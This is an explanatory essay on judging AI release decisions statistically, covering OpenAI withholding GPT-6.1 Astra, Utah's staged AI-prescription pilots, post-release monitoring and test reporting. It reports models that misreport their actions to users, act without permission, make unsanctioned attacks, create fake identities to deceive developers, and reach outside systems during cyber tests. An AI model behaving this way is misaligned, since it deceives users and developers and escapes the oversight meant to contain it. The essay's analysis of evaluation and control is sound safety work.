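In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex because of test results. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

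Gaps in the tests matter less when deciding to hold a model back than when deciding to release it, because tests on other tasks might have found more deception but could not have ruled out the deception already found.

Chance can still produce a false alarm. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. A developer that runs dozens of evaluations will see a few declines by chance, even if the new model is just as good. It can check them by rerunning the same evaluations on fresh items.

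Comparing a model with its predecessor also means that one poor release lowers the standard for the next. On the day the news broke, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and that it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A fixed limit, such as one unauthorised action in 1,000 tasks, would not loosen as models got worse. OpenAI may have had such a limit, since Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

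Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to hold the model back but should not have been the one to decide. Withholding it just before the company's developer conference was expensive, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Competitors may be less willing to accept such losses, so Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Whoever decides, an acceptance rule published in advance would let outsiders see when a developer had broken it.

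OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on these faults. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker is encouraging, but 25 scenarios are a narrow basis for concluding that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Staged release in Utah

A developer can use a *staged release*, giving the model first to a few people under close supervision and then widening access as the results come in. Each stage provides another sample of the model's behavior, drawn from real use, and supervision limits the harm while the sample is still small.

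In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

| Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
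| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | |

If the physicians found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. At 0.6%, 60 patients in 10,000 would get a wrong prescription. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a heart drug. The bound assumes that later patients resemble the first 500 and that physicians notice every error.

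To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If each patient counts once, 95% agreement allows five disagreements in the first 100. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 8% would meet that target 18% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would miss it 8% of the time. With 500 patients, each of these errors would happen less than 1% of the time.

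The requirement of no serious adverse events could easily miss rare ones. If the AI caused one such event per 1,000 patients, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500.

An AI that disagrees with a physician is not necessarily wrong, because physicians also disagree with each other. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore calls for companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate alongside a measured rate of disagreement between people. Nolla's first stage could provide that baseline, since two physicians judge every prescription. An AI that differs from the physicians on 5% of cases is unremarkable if they differ from each other on 4%, but it needs a closer look if they differ on only 0.5%.

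An earlier Utah pilot shows why each kind of task should have its own count. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The company could originally apply to leave full review after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. With ten equally common groups, the company could have applied under the old rule after about 25 prescriptions in each. Twenty-five prescriptions without an error leave an upper bound of 11% on a group's error rate, whereas 250 lower it to 1.2%.

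After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A medical practitioner was still authorising every request, so the absence of reports was evidence about the AI and the practitioner together. The cases where the two disagreed gave better evidence about the AI alone, and Doctronic rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk".

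### What the monthly sample can notice

Once Nolla reaches the last stage, each wrong prescription has about a one in ten chance of being in the month's sample. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews a random 100. If 5% are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include some of the 50 errors. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors in the sample rises only from one to three, so a single month may not reveal the change. If one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, it will take ten months on average for the sample to include one, and by then about nine other patients will have received a wrong prescription.

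A sample of prescriptions also leaves out patients whom the AI wrongly denied one. If the reviewing physician sees only the photographs and answers that the AI saw, both may miss a condition that those don't show.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from an American consumer group, warns that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Reducing review is reasonable if the earlier stages have shown that the error rate is acceptable given the harm an error could cause. For acne creams, 500 clean cases might be enough. But 250 clean renewals would have been weak evidence for reducing review of a drug like flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that Utah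 removed from Doctronic's list.

An update to the model should restart the count. If Nolla replaced its AI after the 500th patient, the 0.6% bound would apply only to the old model. Nolla could test the new model on the 500 stored cases and the more than 10,000 cases that its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* were part of its testing before launch. But developers may have trained the new model on those cases, so physicians should again approve every prescription for the next 100 patients.

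### Monitoring after release

Users of a busy service will soon meet failures that no test of 3,000 items could find. The developer learns of a failure only if a person or a program recognises it. If users make N requests and report a share r of the failures, no reports give an upper bound on the failure rate of about

3 / (N × r).

If users report one in every 100 failures, ten million requests with no complaints provide only as much evidence as 100,000 checked requests with no failures. The absence of complaints provides no evidence about failures that users never recognise.

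Plausible mistakes are the hardest to recognise. In the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, graders found AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive even when they were wrong. A tenant may discover that an option in the lease was misread only years later, when the deadline has passed. The dishonesty that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have made monitoring harder, because users who are given a false account of an agent's actions are less likely to notice what went wrong.

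A company can estimate r by planting known errors among the cases its monitors check and counting how many they catch. This measures only how well the monitors catch errors like the planted ones, so the company should also have experts check a random sample of ordinary uses.

Monitoring is most useful when someone can act on it quickly. In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to human review. This protects later patients, but not the one already harmed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't pause the release at all, because it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

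### Limits that work without finding the failure

When harm can't be undone, the alternative is to restrict what the model can do, even if tests have found no problem. The argument is that any sample of practical size will miss some failures, and a limit on actions covers those too. Nolla's AI may prescribe only certain creams and other topical treatments. It may not order isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Physicians therefore need to know that the block works, rather than predict every mistake that might lead the AI to order the drug. Utah requires fixed rules for this purpose, which makes the block easier to test.

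Agreements in Utah must also limit how many people can use a product, who can use it and where, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. These limits cap the damage from an unknown fault, but they can fail if they depend on bad information. For example, Nolla excludes pregnant patients, but a patient may not know she is pregnant.

AI developers use similar precautions. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's Bloomberg item *OpenAI* (2025). After its models reached outside systems during cyber tests, the company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Those restrictions make an escape harder, whatever fault causes it.

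The objection to limits is that they add costs and delays to every use to prevent harm in a few. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Fadul argued that treating basic acne leaves dermatologists less time for melanoma. The Center for Data Innovation adds that legal uncertainty deters clinicians from using new tools even when they appear safe, and favours supervised pilots over bans.

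The strength of this objection depends on the harm at stake, as the law firm's leases show. Suppose a lawyer can check the model's reading of a lease for $50 and would catch every mistake. For an option lease, the check pays for itself unless the model misreads fewer than one in 400, and 300 clean tests can't show that its error rate is that low. For a standard lease, the model's 1% failure rate costs $1 a lease on average, so the same check would cost 50 times what it saved. Limiting only the most harmful uses can therefore be worthwhile when limiting every use would not be. Utah's acne pilot takes this approach by letting patients with mild acne get treatment now while leaving the riskier drugs to physicians.

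No such calculation is possible for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can credibly estimate the probability or the harm. The case for strict limits is strongest for such a model, since a developer can end an unnecessary delay but can't reverse an epidemic. But the same limits may hold up vaccine research, so developers should state what evidence would lead them to relax a limit.

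### What a test report must state

Readers can judge a release decision only if they know which gaps the tests left. A report needs at least seven items, shown here for the law firm's option leases:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, version 4 misreads at most 1% of option leases. The acceptance rule, fixed before testing, allowed no misreadings in 300. |
| Task family | Typed, English-language leases with an option to buy, of the kind this firm receives |
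| How testers drew the items | At random from the 350 such leases that the firm received in the past seven years |
| Effective sample size | 300, because no two leases came from the same landlord or template |
| Untested areas | Handwritten options and leases in other languages |
| Elicitation effort | The prompt the firm's lawyers will use, with one attempt per lease and no changes during the test |
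| Expiry date | 12 months after the test, or sooner if the model, the prompt or the mix of leases changes |

For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the entry for elicitation must be much longer and cover everything the testers tried.

Stating the task family that was tested can reveal a mismatch with the system's intended use, even when the score is high. *Prescription Refills by AI?* cites company data showing that Doctronic's AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The pilot, however, was for renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Four disagreements in 500 is a good result for urgent care, but it doesn't show how often the AI would renew a drug that a patient should have stopped taking.

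Utah requires public reports to include at least the current stage, the results that justified each advance, the disagreement rates and a general description of the cases in dispute. The reports would be more useful if companies also had to list the kinds of patient that no physician had yet reviewed. The state already limits how long its pilots can run. A first test period can last at most 12 months, and a company can ask for two 12-month extensions, after which the ordinary rules apply again.
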